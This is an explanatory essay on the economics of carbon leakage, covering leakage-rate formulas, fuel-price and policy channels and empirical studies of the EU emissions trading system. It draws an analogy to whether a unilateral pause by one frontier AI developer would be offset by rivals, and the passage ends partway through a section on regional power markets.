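# Carbon leakage and the case for restraint by one AI developer

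## What is carbon leakage, and what would its counterpart in AI be?

Carbon leakage is the change that a climate policy in one country or region causes in greenhouse gas emissions elsewhere. If a government taxes the carbon that its steelworks emit, some steel production may move to countries without such a tax, raising emissions there. *Pollution Taxes and Clean Subsidies in an Open Economy* (Kay, 2025) points out that a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same warming effect wherever it is emitted. The net reduction in emissions is therefore the cut at home minus the rise abroad. The idea came to prominence with the European Union's emissions trading system, which caps total emissions and lets firms buy and sell permits under the cap. European manufacturers and politicians worried that factories would leave.

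People who work on artificial intelligence make a similar claim about their own field. They argue that if one of the companies building the most capable AI systems stopped for the sake of safety, its rivals would carry on or even speed up, so the stop would achieve little. But climate economists have had to learn to distinguish carrying on from speeding up.

### The leakage rate

The standard measure is a ratio. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) defines leakage as the increase in emissions outside the countries that take action, divided by the reduction inside them. (The IPCC, or Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, is the United Nations body that assesses climate research.) Written out with the causal condition that economists attach to it:

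leakage rate = rise in emissions elsewhere that the policy causes ÷ cut in emissions at home

Suppose a country cuts its emissions by 100 million tonnes a year, and the policy causes emissions elsewhere to rise by 20 million tonnes. The leakage rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%, and the world total falls by 80 million tonnes. In general:

fall in world emissions = (1 − leakage rate) × cut at home

Leakage therefore raises the cost of reducing world emissions. At a leakage rate of 20%, each tonne cut from the world total costs the country 1.25 times as much as each tonne cut from its own. At 70%, it costs about 3.3 times as much. A rate of 70% is plausible for a small country that trades heavily. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020), a modelling study of Denmark, estimates a rate of around 70% for a national carbon tax, which means world emissions would still fall, but only by about 30%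 of the Danish cut.

When leakage is 100%, a policy does not reduce total emissions. Perino, Ritz and van Benthem (2021) give a hypothetical Dutch example in *Overlapping Climate Policies*. The Netherlands puts its own carbon price on power stations, and their emissions fall by one tonne. Dutch consumers still want the electricity, so the country imports it, and power stations in neighbouring countries emit one tonne more.

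If the leakage rate is above 100%, the cut at home raises the world total. For that to happen through relocation, production abroad must be dirtier than the production it displaces. If a steelworks that emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel closes, and a foreign plant that emits 2.5 tonnes makes all of the lost steel, the rate is 125%. Görlach and Zelljadt (2018), in *Forms and Channels of Carbon Leakage*, a study for the German Environment Agency, call such rates possible but note that they rest on strong assumptions. The IPCC cites a well-known 2005 model by the economist Mustafa Babiker that produced estimates from 25% to 130%, the higher ones partly because Babiker treated the products of different countries as identical. The IPCC thought rates above 100% unlikely in practice, because the industries that can easily move abroad produced only 15–20% of industrialised countries'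 carbon dioxide and governments tended to exempt or protect them.

More recent modelling fits that judgement. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, collected estimates from 25 modelling studies and found none above 90%. Backfire looks more plausible between close neighbours. Perino and colleagues show that when one member of a shared carbon market restricts its dirty production, for instance by phasing out coal, the other members increase theirs, and the leakage rate sometimes exceeds 100%.

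The leakage rate can also be negative, meaning that emissions elsewhere fall because of the cut at home. At −10%, a cut of 100 million tonnes lowers the world total by 110 million. Chen and colleagues describe one way this can happen: a carbon price encourages firms to develop cleaner technology, which then spreads to places that have no carbon price. Second, a country that supports wind power or energy efficiency needs less electricity from fossil fuels, including electricity it used to import. Baylis, Fullerton and Karney (2014), in *Negative Leakage*, found a third mechanism. An industry that has to pay a carbon tax replaces carbon with clean inputs, which may draw resources away from other industries, so that they shrink and emit less.

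Negative leakage is not necessarily good, however. In *Leakage, Welfare, and Cost-Effectiveness of Carbon Policy* (2013), the same three economists examined the cost of the tax without counting its climate benefit. In their model, the tax made people worse off whenever leakage was negative.

Economists call this a second-best problem. A government cannot tax emissions in other countries, and when one condition for an optimum cannot be met, meeting the others may not help. Gradoz (2025), in *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*, compares this to discovering halfway through a chocolate cake recipe that there is no chocolate, when the sensible course is to buy a cake or bake something else.

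### Leakage and replacement

The formula counts an increase in emissions elsewhere as leakage only if the cut at home caused it. The IPCC's 2007 wording leaves this condition implicit. Its 2014 report, which Görlach and Zelljadt quote, states that the reduction at home is relative to a baseline and that the increase elsewhere comes about through "induced changes" in prices, production or trade. Emissions that others would have produced anyway are part of the baseline, so they are not leakage.

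Carbon leakage is easily confused with production moving abroad for other reasons. Aluminium production in the EU has fallen since the late 1990s, and the EU introduced a carbon price over the same period. But the decline began well before the emissions trading system existed, and Görlach and Zelljadt attribute it to high energy prices, overcapacity and the removal of import tariffs, among other causes. European steel producers also lost market share to Asian ones, mostly because European demand fell while Asian countries were building roads, buildings and machinery. Much of this production would have moved even without a carbon price.

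The IPCC's 2014 report called relocation caused by climate policy "strong" leakage and relocation with other causes "weak" leakage. The labels are unfortunate because they suggest two degrees of the same thing, and European specialists do not count the weak kind as leakage at all. "Replacement" is a better word for what others would have done anyway.

Suppose, in the earlier example, that emissions abroad were going to rise by 50 million tonnes whatever the first country did. The country cuts its own emissions by 100 million tonnes, and emissions abroad then rise by 70 million. Only 20 million of that rise is leakage, because the other 50 million is replacement and would have happened anyway. The leakage rate is still 20%, though someone who only compared emissions before and after the cut might conclude that most of it had leaked away. The world total falls by 30 million tonnes instead of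 rising by 50 million, so the policy makes the same difference as before, 80 million tonnes.

"Others will do it anyway" and "others will do more if I stop" are separate claims. Only the second is about how others react to restraint, so the first can be true even if leakage is zero. For example, a chart of fast-growing emissions abroad supports the first claim but is not evidence for the second.

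The second claim is also much harder to check, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the policy, so researchers have to estimate it. Görlach and Zelljadt add that this baseline keeps changing with fuel prices and demand, and that the cost of climate policy is usually a minor factor in where companies choose to produce. A small effect is difficult to isolate from these larger changes.

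### What an AI pause would stop

The AI models discussed here are large sets of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts these numbers until the model turns inputs, such as questions, into useful outputs. Training takes a great deal of computing power, which is the work done by large numbers of specialised chips. Developers measure it by counting arithmetic operations.

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that trains the most capable models of its time. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines the term more precisely, by the amount of computation used in training. Under the law, a frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), and a frontier developer is anyone who has trained one or begun to. Because a fixed threshold can become outdated as models advance, the law also requires a state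 department to reconsider the definitions every year.

Many leading companies keep their models' weights secret and sell access to the models, while others publish the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download and freely modify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them. In February 2026, that report put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), from August, describes the lag as only several months.

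A company can also learn from a closed model without seeing its weights. In distillation, engineers ask a strong model many questions and train their own model on the answers. A developer that is behind can use distillation to learn some of what the leader paid to discover.

Proposals for a pause mostly concern frontier models. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?*, a LessWrong post, says they usually call for stopping training above some threshold of capability, at least for some months. People could keep using existing models, and weights that are already public would stay public. The purpose is to gain time, because safety research is slow and developers may need to hold capabilities back while it catches up, as an Anthropic employee argues in a personal capacity in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. Restraint is unilateral when a company or country holds back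 without any assurance that others will do the same.

### Capability leakage

If a pause is meant to gain time, the natural counterpart of a cut in tonnes is a delay in when the world reaches some dangerous capability. Capability leakage is the part of that delay that is lost because rivals speed up in response. It is a working term for this comparison, not an established measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same everywhere, but researchers disagree about how to measure what an AI model can do, let alone when a rival would have matched it.

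Suppose Company A is on course to reach a certain capability in month 12, and Company B in month 18. A then pauses for a year, which moves its date to month 24. If B keeps to its plans, the capability first appears in month 18 instead of month 12. A's twelve-month pause has delayed the capability by only six months, but none of the shortfall is leakage, because B would have reached the capability in month 18 anyway.

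Leakage enters only if B changes its pace because A has stopped.

| When B gets there | Delay compared with no pause | Capability leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Month 18, as planned | 6 months | None |
| Month 16 | 4 months | 2 months (33%) |
| Month 10 | 2 months earlier than without the pause | 8 months (133%, backfire) |
| Month 20 | 8 months | −2 months (−33%, negative leakage) |

The case in the last row could occur if B had been distilling A's newest models or copying its published research, because A's pause would leave B with less to copy.

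Carbon emissions add up, so a country's cut lowers the total by the same amount whatever other countries would have emitted anyway. In AI, the date on which a capability first exists depends on whoever gets there first, so replacement limits how long a pause can delay it. If B in the example were only one month behind, A's year-long pause would delay the capability by one month, even with no leakage. "Others will do it anyway" is therefore a more serious objection in AI than in climate policy, at least if what matters is when the capability first arrives. The objection is weaker if the danger grows with the number of companies that have the capability, because then having one fewer reduces the danger.

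Arguments about pausing often combine the claims of replacement and leakage. *What If Anthropic Is Right*, a trade-press essay prompted by Anthropic's reasoning about pausing, warns that a developer that stopped alone would almost certainly lose its position. That requires only replacement, meaning that the others keep going. The essay then predicts that capital, engineers and customers would move to the competitors. Whether that is leakage depends on what the competitors would have had otherwise. An engineer who moves to a competitor speeds it up only if it could not have hired someone equally good, and an investor's money speeds it up only if it was short of money.

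## Why would emission cuts leak, and how much do models predict?

A leakage rate adds up several largely unrelated reactions to an emission cut. A foreign steelmaker wins a customer, a motorist abroad drives more because petrol has become cheaper, and a government relaxes its climate plans because another country has cut emissions. Each reaction raises emissions elsewhere, at a different speed. These differences matter for the comparison with AI because a pause can speed up a rival only through some reaction of this kind.

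Chen and colleagues sort the reactions into five channels: competitiveness, energy, technology, income, and "internal" leakage between firms or industries within the economy with the policy. Their list omits foreign governments' responses, which economists have mostly studied with game theory.

### Lost sales and new factories

A carbon price makes it more expensive to produce steel, cement or aluminium. If foreign competitors do not pay it, home producers can raise their prices and lose customers, or keep their prices and earn less. Customers can switch to foreign suppliers within months, while lower profits affect production more slowly, by influencing where companies build their next plants.

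The German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt 2026) considers the loss of market share well established for industries that face strong international competition. It is more cautious about relocation, because companies cannot easily move existing plants.

How much emissions abroad rise depends on how much of the lost output foreign plants replace and on how dirty those plants are:

leakage rate = share of lost output made abroad × (foreign emissions per tonne of product ÷ home emissions per tonne of product)

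Suppose a carbon price closes plants that emitted 100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Foreign plants take over 60% of the output and emit twice as much per tonne of product. Their emissions rise by 120 tonnes, so the leakage rate is 120% and the policy raises global emissions, even though 40% of the output is no longer produced anywhere. If the foreign plants were as clean as the ones that closed, the rate would be 60%.

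This formula assumes that the whole cut at home comes from producing less. If half of the 100 tonnes comes instead from cleaner processes in plants that stay open, foreign plants replace only half as much output, their emissions rise by 60 tonnes, and the leakage rate drops to 60%. A policy backfires this way only if its emission cuts come much more from lower output than from cleaner production.

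### Cheaper fuel abroad

Emissions can also leak through the oil price, even if no factory loses orders. *Climate policies in the Nordics* (Calmfors and Hassler, 2019) explains that when a country uses less oil, the world price falls and consumers elsewhere use more. A producer such as Norway can instead sell less oil, but that raises the price and gives other producers a reason to pump more.

The size of both effects depends on how strongly buyers and sellers respond to the price. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1%. Let *e* be the elasticity of demand (ignoring its minus sign) and *h* the elasticity of supply. If *e* is 0.5, a 1% fall in the price makes people use 0.5% more oil.

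Now suppose that one country cuts its oil use by a fixed amount, and that the rest of the world accounts for a share *s* of consumption. The price falls by some small percentage, *x*, until the market balances again. World production then falls by *hx* percent. Consumption in the rest of the world rises by *ex* percent, which is *esx* percent of the world total. The fall in production and the rise in foreign consumption must together equal the country's cut, so the cut is (*h* + *es*)*x*. Foreign consumers take up *esx* of it:

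leakage from a cut in demand = *es* ÷ (*h* + *es*)

If a country withholds oil instead, the price rises by *x* percent. Consumers everywhere use *ex* percent less. Other producers, whose share of world production is now *s*, add *hsx* percent. These two responses fill the gap that the country has left:

leakage from a cut in supply = *hs* ÷ (*hs* + *e*)

With *e* = 0.5, *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.9, a cut in demand leaks 0.45 ÷ 1.45, or 31%. A cut in supply leaks 0.9 ÷ 1.4, or 64%.

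Withholding supply leaks more in this example because producers respond to the price twice as strongly as consumers do. Producers pump less when demand falls, which reduces emissions, but when one country withholds supply, other producers pump more, and that extra output is the leakage. If *e* were 1 and *h* were 0.5, the two leakage rates would be swapped.

At the extreme, producers would extract the same amount at any price. Then *h* is zero, and other countries burn every barrel that one country saves. The economist Hans-Werner Sinn takes a view close to this, arguing that reductions in fossil fuel use in one place are offset elsewhere (Sinn 2023). On the same assumption, however, withholding supply would not leak at all, because no other producer would extract more in response.

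Researchers disagree widely about the elasticities. *Climate Policies in a Fossil Fuel Producing Country* (Fæhn, Hagem and colleagues, 2014) cites long-run estimates for demand that range from 0.84 for petrol down to about 0.01 for oil. For a small country, *s* is close to 1, so the leakage rate depends almost entirely on the ratio between the two elasticities rather than their size. About half of any cut leaks whether both are 0.5 or both are 0.01.

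Fæhn and colleagues applied this reasoning to Norway, using a model of the world markets for oil, coal and gas. They set the elasticities of oil demand and of oil supply outside OPEC, the group of oil-exporting countries, at 0.5 each. In their main case, OPEC chooses its output to maximise its income. The table shows the fall in world emissions when Norway extracts or burns less oil, in tonnes per tonne of carbon dioxide that the oil would have released.

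| Assumption about the oil market | Norway extracts one tonne less | Norway burns one tonne less |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| OPEC behaves like any other producer | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| OPEC keeps its output fixed | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| OPEC keeps the price fixed | about 0 | 1.03 |
| Supply responds twice as strongly as demand | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| Demand responds twice as strongly as supply | 0.53 | 0.50 |

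In the main case, about 65% of a production cut leaks, compared with about 32% of a consumption cut. These rates happen to be close to those in the worked example, but the gap between them has a different cause. The oil market alone would produce similar rates for the two cuts, 55% and 45%. Coal and gas account for most of the remaining difference. When Norway withholds oil, the price rises and some foreign users switch to coal and gas, which adds about 9 percentage points to leakage. When Norway burns less oil, foreign users switch the other way, which subtracts about 9 points. The model also counts emissions from extracting fuel, which is why one result can be slightly above one tonne.

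A measure that leaks can still be cheaper than one that doesn't, so choosing between emission cuts requires comparing their costs as well as their leakage rates. Norway produces about 2% of the world's oil and consumes less than 0.3%, and some of its ageing fields make little profit. Fæhn and colleagues calculated that Norway could achieve a given reduction in world emissions most cheaply by getting two thirds of it from lower oil production. Relying on lower consumption alone would more than double the cost.

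Both formulas compare one settled state of the market with another. But oil that stays in the ground this year can be sold next year, and owners who expect stricter climate policy may hurry to sell before it comes, which economists call the green paradox. The size of this effect is uncertain, since the prospect of lower prices also discourages companies from opening new fields. Announcing a future cut in supply can have the opposite effect. In the model in *Supply- versus Demand-Side Policies in the Presence of Carbon Leakage* (Hagem and Storrøsten, 2019), a credible announcement delays emissions abroad.

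### Incomes, and gaps in what the policy covers

Climate policy also changes how much people can afford to buy. A country whose industries lose sales becomes somewhat poorer and may import less, while the countries that gain those sales become richer. The combined effect on emissions is hard to estimate, and Chen and colleagues found that modellers disagree even on its direction. Two studies suggest that it lowers emissions elsewhere, and another suggests that it raises them.

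Internal leakage happens because few policies cover a whole economy. Emissions trading systems often exempt small plants, and if the small plants are dirtier, the exemption helps the dirtier firms grow. A policy that covers only power stations makes electricity more expensive, so some households and firms burn gas or oil themselves. Unlike the other kinds of leakage, internal leakage shows up in the country's own emissions statistics.

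Partial coverage can also help. The model in which Baylis and colleagues found negative leakage has two industries, which can also stand for two countries, and each uses carbon and a clean input such as machinery. The total amount of the clean input is fixed, but it can move freely between them. A tax on carbon in one industry then has two effects on emissions in the other:

- Consumers switch to the untaxed product, so its makers produce and emit more.
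- Firms in the taxed industry replace carbon with machinery, leaving less machinery for the untaxed industry, which produces and emits less.

The change in the other industry's emissions is proportional to σ<sub>U</sub> − σ<sub>Y</sub>, where σ<sub>U</sub> measures how readily consumers switch between the products and σ<sub>Y</sub> measures how readily the taxed firms switch between inputs. Leakage is therefore negative whenever σ<sub>Y</sub> is larger.

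Suppose each industry uses half of the machinery and carbon makes up half of the taxed industry's costs. Suppose also that consumers are reluctant to switch between the two industries' goods (σ<sub>U</sub> = 0.5), while taxed firms easily switch from carbon to machinery (σ<sub>Y</sub> = 2). Raising the tax by 10% then lowers emissions in the untaxed industry by nearly 4%. If the two industries initially emitted the same amount, the leakage rate is about −23%.

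Electricity is the most promising case, because people need it at almost any price while power companies can choose between fuels and wind turbines. Steel from two countries is the opposite case, since buyers hardly care where it comes from. The model also leaves out world trade in oil, and therefore the fuel-price effect. *Can a Unilateral Carbon Tax Reduce Emissions Elsewhere?*, a summary of related research, describes the model as a demonstration that negative leakage is possible, not a realistic picture. It notes that more detailed models suggest leakage offsets 15–25% of a cut.

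### How other governments respond

The discussion so far has assumed that foreign governments don't respond. *Global environmental problems* (Hoel, 1991) examines what happens if they adjust their policies when one country cuts emissions by more than its self-interest requires.

*Unilateral actions* (Brandt, 2003) explains the reasoning with two countries. Each benefits from the total cut in emissions but pays only for its own part, so it keeps cutting until removing one more tonne would cost it as much as it would gain. If the first country then cuts more, the total cut grows and removing another tonne is worth less to the second country, which therefore cuts less.

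Let *b* be the rate at which the value of cutting another tonne falls as the total cut grows, and *c* the rate at which the cost of cutting another tonne rises as a country cuts more. The second country undoes a share *b* ÷ (*b* + *c*) of the first country's extra cut. If *b* is 1 and *c* is 3, the share is 25%. The share is always below 100%, because the second country's cost of cutting another tonne falls as it cuts less. If every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage however much the world emits, *b* is zero and the second country has no reason to react.

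Hoel nevertheless concluded that an environmental group might be unwise to press its government to cut emissions alone. At best, world emissions fall by less than the country's own cut, and they can even rise if acting early changes the result of later negotiations.

Brandt objects that other governments may learn from an early cut. Suppose cutting emissions costs about the same everywhere, but only one government knows the cost is low. It can convince the others by making a cut so large that it would be too expensive if costs were high, and they then cut more as well. In a later paper, Brandt (2013) reaches a similar result for a government whose cut reveals that it expects severe damage from pollution. In both cases, leakage through government policy becomes negative.

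The government most likely to go first is the one most optimistic that others will follow, so it has probably overestimated the response. Brandt compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overvalued the prize. A country that goes first may therefore do some good, but less than it hoped.

Copeland and Taylor (2005), in *Free trade and global warming*, divide a trading country's reaction to emission cuts elsewhere into free riding, a shift towards polluting goods, and an income effect. The income effect can work against the other two, because a country that grows richer by selling more may want a cleaner environment and tax its pollution more heavily.

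### Where the research goes

Cleaner technology that spreads abroad is the most familiar source of negative leakage. Greaker, Golombek and Hoel (2019), in *Global impact of national climate policy in the Nordic countries*, judged better clean technology to be the most viable way for small countries to influence emission cuts elsewhere. But climate policy can also push research in the wrong direction.

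*The dynamic impact of unilateral environmental policies* (Hemous, 2016) models a North that adopts climate policy and a South that does not. The two regions trade a polluting product, which firms can make with clean or dirty technology. Firms hire more researchers in the industries that sell more. Within the polluting industry, researchers tend to work on whichever technology is already ahead, because it is easier to build on.

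If the North's only policy is a carbon tax, part of the polluting industry moves to the South. The industry there earns more and employs more researchers, and if dirty technology is more advanced than clean technology, most of them improve dirty technology. That strengthens the South's advantage in the polluting product and draws still more production there. In the 2013 version of the paper, Hemous concludes that such a tax may speed up environmental damage. Ordinary leakage estimates leave out this effect because they treat technology as fixed.

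The result depends on what researchers can choose to work on. In an earlier model by Corrado Di Maria and Edwin van der Werf, innovation always reduced leakage. Hemous points out that in that model, researchers could choose only between energy-intensive industries and others, so they could not make an energy-intensive industry cleaner or dirtier. Hemous's result also reverses if the North temporarily subsidises clean research and taxes trade, so that it takes over the polluting industry and cleans it up.

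The basic version of Hemous's model assumes that knowledge stays in the country that produced it. Hemous also tested a version in which the less advanced region partly catches up in each period. In that version, a carbon tax alone still failed to prevent disaster, but with the subsidies and a tariff, Northern knowledge could turn Southern research towards clean technology. The Frisch Centre's *Effective climate policies with trade and international technology spillovers* summarises a related model by Inge van den Bijgaart, in which neither the United States nor the European Union is large enough to redirect the world's research alone.

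### What the models predict

Most estimates that combine several channels come from computable general equilibrium models, which are systems of equations that describe all the markets of an economy at once, usually for many countries. A modeller fits the equations to real data on production and trade, adds a carbon price in one region and computes the prices at which every market balances again. The modeller then calculates the leakage rate by comparing emissions in this run with those in a baseline run with no carbon price.

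The results depend on what the modeller assumes:

- **Trade.** Most models treat the same product from different countries as similar but not identical. A number called the Armington elasticity sets how readily buyers switch between, say, German and Turkish steel. Modellers take it from past trade, and higher values usually give more leakage.
- **Investment.** Many models do not let capital cross borders. They therefore leave out new factories abroad, which tends to make leakage look too small.
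- **Technology.** Many models ignore technology that improves in response to the policy. That can make leakage look too large if clean technology spreads, or too small if Hemous is right about dirty research.
- **Time.** Most models compare two settled states, so they give no indication of how quickly leakage happens.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 25 modelling studies containing 217 estimates of leakage, which range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of 27%. They call the mean illustrative and warn against applying it to other emissions trading systems, because a few large systems dominate the evidence. Differences between studies accounted for nearly half of the variation that their analysis left unexplained. Leakage could also exceed the top of this range. One study in the review estimated 42% for a policy that moved American power stations from coal to gas, but warned that the total could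 exceed 100% once the unwanted coal was exported and gas production grew.

General equilibrium models gave leakage rates about 17 percentage points lower than other models did, after allowing for differences in the policies. This is probably because the other models often cover only the energy sector or one carbon-intensive industry, where leakage is high, and leave out adjustments in the wider economy that reduce it. However, two earlier reviews found higher rates in general equilibrium models. Chen and colleagues suggest that those reviews included unusually low estimates from the other models. Until someone resolves the disagreement, the type of model is a poor guide to whether an estimate is too high or too low.

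Leakage rates were lower where the policy covered more of the world's emissions or included measures against leakage. Higher carbon prices, unexpectedly, also went with lower leakage rates. Chen and colleagues describe this effect as close to zero, at about 0.2 percentage points for each dollar, though it would add up to 10 points over a gap of 50 dollars. The effect was not statistically significant among models other than general equilibrium models.

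The leakage rate need not rise with the carbon price, because it is a ratio. A higher price may drive more emissions abroad and also cut more at home, leaving the ratio unchanged. The rate given by the two fuel-price formulas doesn't depend on the size of the cut either. But a steelmaker worried about losing orders cares about the amount of production that moves, which can grow with the carbon price even if the rate does not. There may also be a carbon price above which relocation becomes profitable. Umweltbundesamt notes that some recent studies find a greater risk of leakage at higher carbon prices.

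## What happened when regions priced carbon alone?

Warnings that rivals would profit if one AI developer paused are still untested, but economists have had two decades to check whether the EU's emissions trading system, which began in 2005, drove factories abroad. Most have found little leakage. Those who found more leakage often looked at different evidence, such as African subsidiaries, or investment instead of trade.

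### Four kinds of evidence

Chen and colleagues, whose modelling estimates averaged 27%, also pooled studies of trading systems already in force. They discarded 15 of the 38 studies they found because the risk of bias was too high, and grouped the rest by what the researchers measured.

| What the researchers measured | Pooled effect | 95% interval | Studies pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods, by value or by carbon content | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 | 3 |
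| Emissions that companies shift to their own plants outside the priced region | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 | 4 |
| Electricity generated outside the priced region | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 | 4 |
| Number or value of investments outside the priced region | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 | 4 |

The interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. Only the one for investment excludes zero.

None of these figures is a leakage rate. The trade figure is a change of about 3% in trade, or in the carbon emitted in making the traded goods. Suppose making a region's imports emits 200 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the region's carbon price cuts emissions at home by 40 million. A 3% rise in the imports' emissions would be 6 million tonnes, or 15% of the cut. The two ends of the interval would correspond to leakage rates of −15% and 45%. A result that is "not statistically significant" can therefore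 be compatible with both no leakage and more leakage than the average model predicts.

The investment figure is an even poorer measure of leakage, because it counts subsidiaries or money, not emissions. A new foreign subsidiary could be a steelworks or a sales office.

### Trade in goods

If a carbon price drives production abroad, some of the lost output should come back as imports. Naegele and Zaklan (2019), in *Does the EU ETS Cause Carbon Leakage in European Manufacturing?*, looked for this in the value of Europe's manufacturing trade and in the carbon embodied in that trade. They found no evidence of leakage with any of four measures of how strict the policy was, but they had data for only three years (2004, 2007 and 2011).

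Kuusi and Wang (2022), in *Trade Flows, Carbon Leakage, and the EU Emissions Trading System*, reached a different conclusion using annual data for 60 countries from 2000 to 2018. They estimated that the trading system raised the carbon content of imports from countries outside it by about 12%, and the carbon emitted per dollar of those imports by about 4%.

Both estimates assume that the system changes imports and exports by equal and opposite amounts. When Kuusi and Wang dropped that assumption, they found that the carbon intensity of imports rose by only about 1%, while that of exports fell by 6%. Much of the 4% therefore reflects cleaner production in Europe, which is the policy's aim. The carbon content of imports was still about 9% higher, although neither their value nor their carbon intensity had risen by much. Kuusi and Wang prefer the estimates that keep the assumption, which have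 more statistical power. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they conclude that leakage moderately increased the total carbon embodied in the EU's trade.

European producers can also lose customers in third countries, and a study of imports would miss that. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021), an International Monetary Fund working paper, studied energy prices in 38 countries, because taxes have made these vary far more than carbon prices. When an industry's energy price rose by 10%, its emissions fell by about 5% and the carbon embodied in its exports by about 3%. Imports hardly changed. Misch and Wingender conclude that leakage could be larger than existing estimates suggest. But not all of the fall in exported carbon is leakage, since exporters may sell as much as before and pollute less.

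The best-known evidence of leakage through trade concerns the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty in which industrialised countries accepted limits on their emissions. The economists Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr used data from 1995 to 2007 to compare trade before and after countries ratified it. They estimated that ratification caused a rise of about 8% in the carbon embodied in imports from countries without limits, and a rise of about 3% in the carbon intensity of those imports.

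Misch and Wingender describe this result as controversial. The treaty bound whole countries, so Aichele and Felbermayr could not compare covered industries with uncovered ones. Anything else that changed a country's trade around ratification could look like an effect of the treaty. China, for example, joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, shortly before many countries ratified. It is also unclear how the treaty could have moved production so early, since its limits applied only from 2008.

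### Rising emissions abroad

In *Benefits and costs of the ETS in the EU*, a European Central Bank working paper, Böning, Di Nino and Folger (2023) compared industries covered by the EU's emissions trading system with the same industries in other countries between 2000 and 2016. They credit the system with cutting EU emissions by 2 to 2.5 percentage points a year. But emissions from these industries rose outside the EU by more than they fell inside it, and they take this divergence as evidence of leakage.

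The comparison does not separate leakage from replacement, and Asia's building boom would have raised steel and cement production even without the EU's policy. If the policy had caused the whole rise abroad, it would have backfired. If some of the rise was leakage, the comparison also exaggerates what the policy achieved in Europe, because leakage widens the gap between the two groups.

Hanyi Wang (2025), in *Carbon Leakage through Supply Chain Adjustments*, came closer to isolating the policy's effect. Permit prices sometimes jump when European regulators announce a change in the supply of permits. News about the wider economy is unlikely to arrive at the same moment, so Wang could treat the jumps as changes in policy alone. After a jump, European industries bought more of their carbon-intensive inputs from eight emerging economies, including China and India. These economies' share of such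 inputs, usually about 6%, rose by about 0.2 percentage points over two years and then returned to normal.

Wang did not measure emissions. The response was also about as strong in low-emitting industries as in high-emitting ones, which is odd if carbon costs were the reason. Wang suggests the adjustment spread between industries through supply chains.

### Companies that could move

Multinational companies should find it easiest to shift production, because they already own plants elsewhere. *Searching for carbon leaks in multinational companies* (Dechezleprêtre, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2021) used the emissions that 1,122 multinationals reported, region by region, to the Carbon Disclosure Project, a non-profit. The EU's trading system covered 261 of them. If these companies had moved emissions out of Europe, Europe's share of their total emissions would have fallen faster than it did in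 the other companies, but this did not happen between 2007 and 2014.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues ruled out a leakage rate above 14% within companies. The regulated companies even reduced their emissions outside Europe, perhaps because they introduced cleaner technology in all their plants. The study could not detect sales lost to other companies.

A study of French manufacturers by Jonathan Colmer and others, cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, also suggests that little carbon leaked. Manufacturers under the European trading system cut their emissions by 8–12% between 2008 and 2012, compared with similar companies outside it. They did so without employing fewer people or producing less value, which left little lost output for foreign plants to replace.

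Känzig, Marenz and Olbert (2024) are less reassuring in *Carbon Leakage to Developing Countries*. They point out that the companies reporting to the Carbon Disclosure Project are mostly large and listed, and may understate their emissions. They instead used maps of emissions to track changes around almost 16,000 African subsidiaries of more than 1,500 multinationals.

In 2014, France introduced a carbon tax and Germany did not. Emissions around the African subsidiaries of French companies then rose by about 2.4% more than around those of German companies. Känzig and colleagues also compared all the companies by how much of their business was in European countries with high carbon prices. A one-standard-deviation increase in this exposure, roughly the typical difference between companies, raised emissions around their African subsidiaries by more than 2%. The effect was stronger in African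 countries with weaker environmental rules.

A 2% rise at African sites could be small compared with the cut in Europe, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict a leakage rate below 14%. But Känzig and colleagues also found that the companies invested less in Europe without investing less worldwide. Among companies whose worldwide emissions they could observe, total emissions did not change significantly. Most of the emissions cut in Europe may have moved elsewhere, or the data may have been too noisy to show a fall.

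Investment abroad has responded more clearly than emissions. In *Does the EU Emissions Trading System induce investment leakage?*, Koch and Basse Mama (2019) matched German multinationals in the trading system with similar ones outside it. They found almost no average effect on investment outside the EU (−0.2%), but the estimate was so imprecise that a change of around 30% in either direction would also have fitted the data.

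One group of companies that could move easily increased its investment outside the EU by 52%, give or take 47 percentage points. These companies were not in energy-intensive industries and emitted little, so their investment abroad could move few emissions. Other studies in the review by Chen and colleagues found that polluting industries shifted investment, but one of those studies judged the overall effect to be small.

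Koch and Basse Mama also found that companies in the trading system had increased the number of their affiliates outside the EU by about 28%, again with wide uncertainty. They suspect that the companies were preparing to relocate later. Koch warned in a press release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, *Little to no evidence for alleged industrial exodus due to climate policy*, that the situation might still change.

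Companies have tended to predict more relocation than they have carried out. In a survey of about 800 manufacturers in six EU countries, also cited by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, those in the trading system were more likely than others to say that future carbon prices might lead them to shrink their European operations. Yet PIK notes that official investment data had not shown the large-scale relocation such surveys suggested. In September 2024, the Bundesbank's *What impact does European climate policy have on German foreign direct investment?* still reported no significant evidence that German companies were moving production to countries with weaker climate policy. However, companies with high emissions already had more of their business outside Europe, and since 2014 companies with large foreign investments have cut their emissions less than others in the same industry.

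### Leakage between neighbours

Leakage is easier to find when only part of a country prices carbon. Several states in the north-eastern United States cap the emissions of their power stations under the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, but their grids connect them to states without a cap. Fell and Maniloff (2018), in *Leakage in regional environmental policy*, used detailed data on generation and transmission and found that power stations in the capped states burned less coal, while efficient gas-fired stations in the surrounding region generated more.

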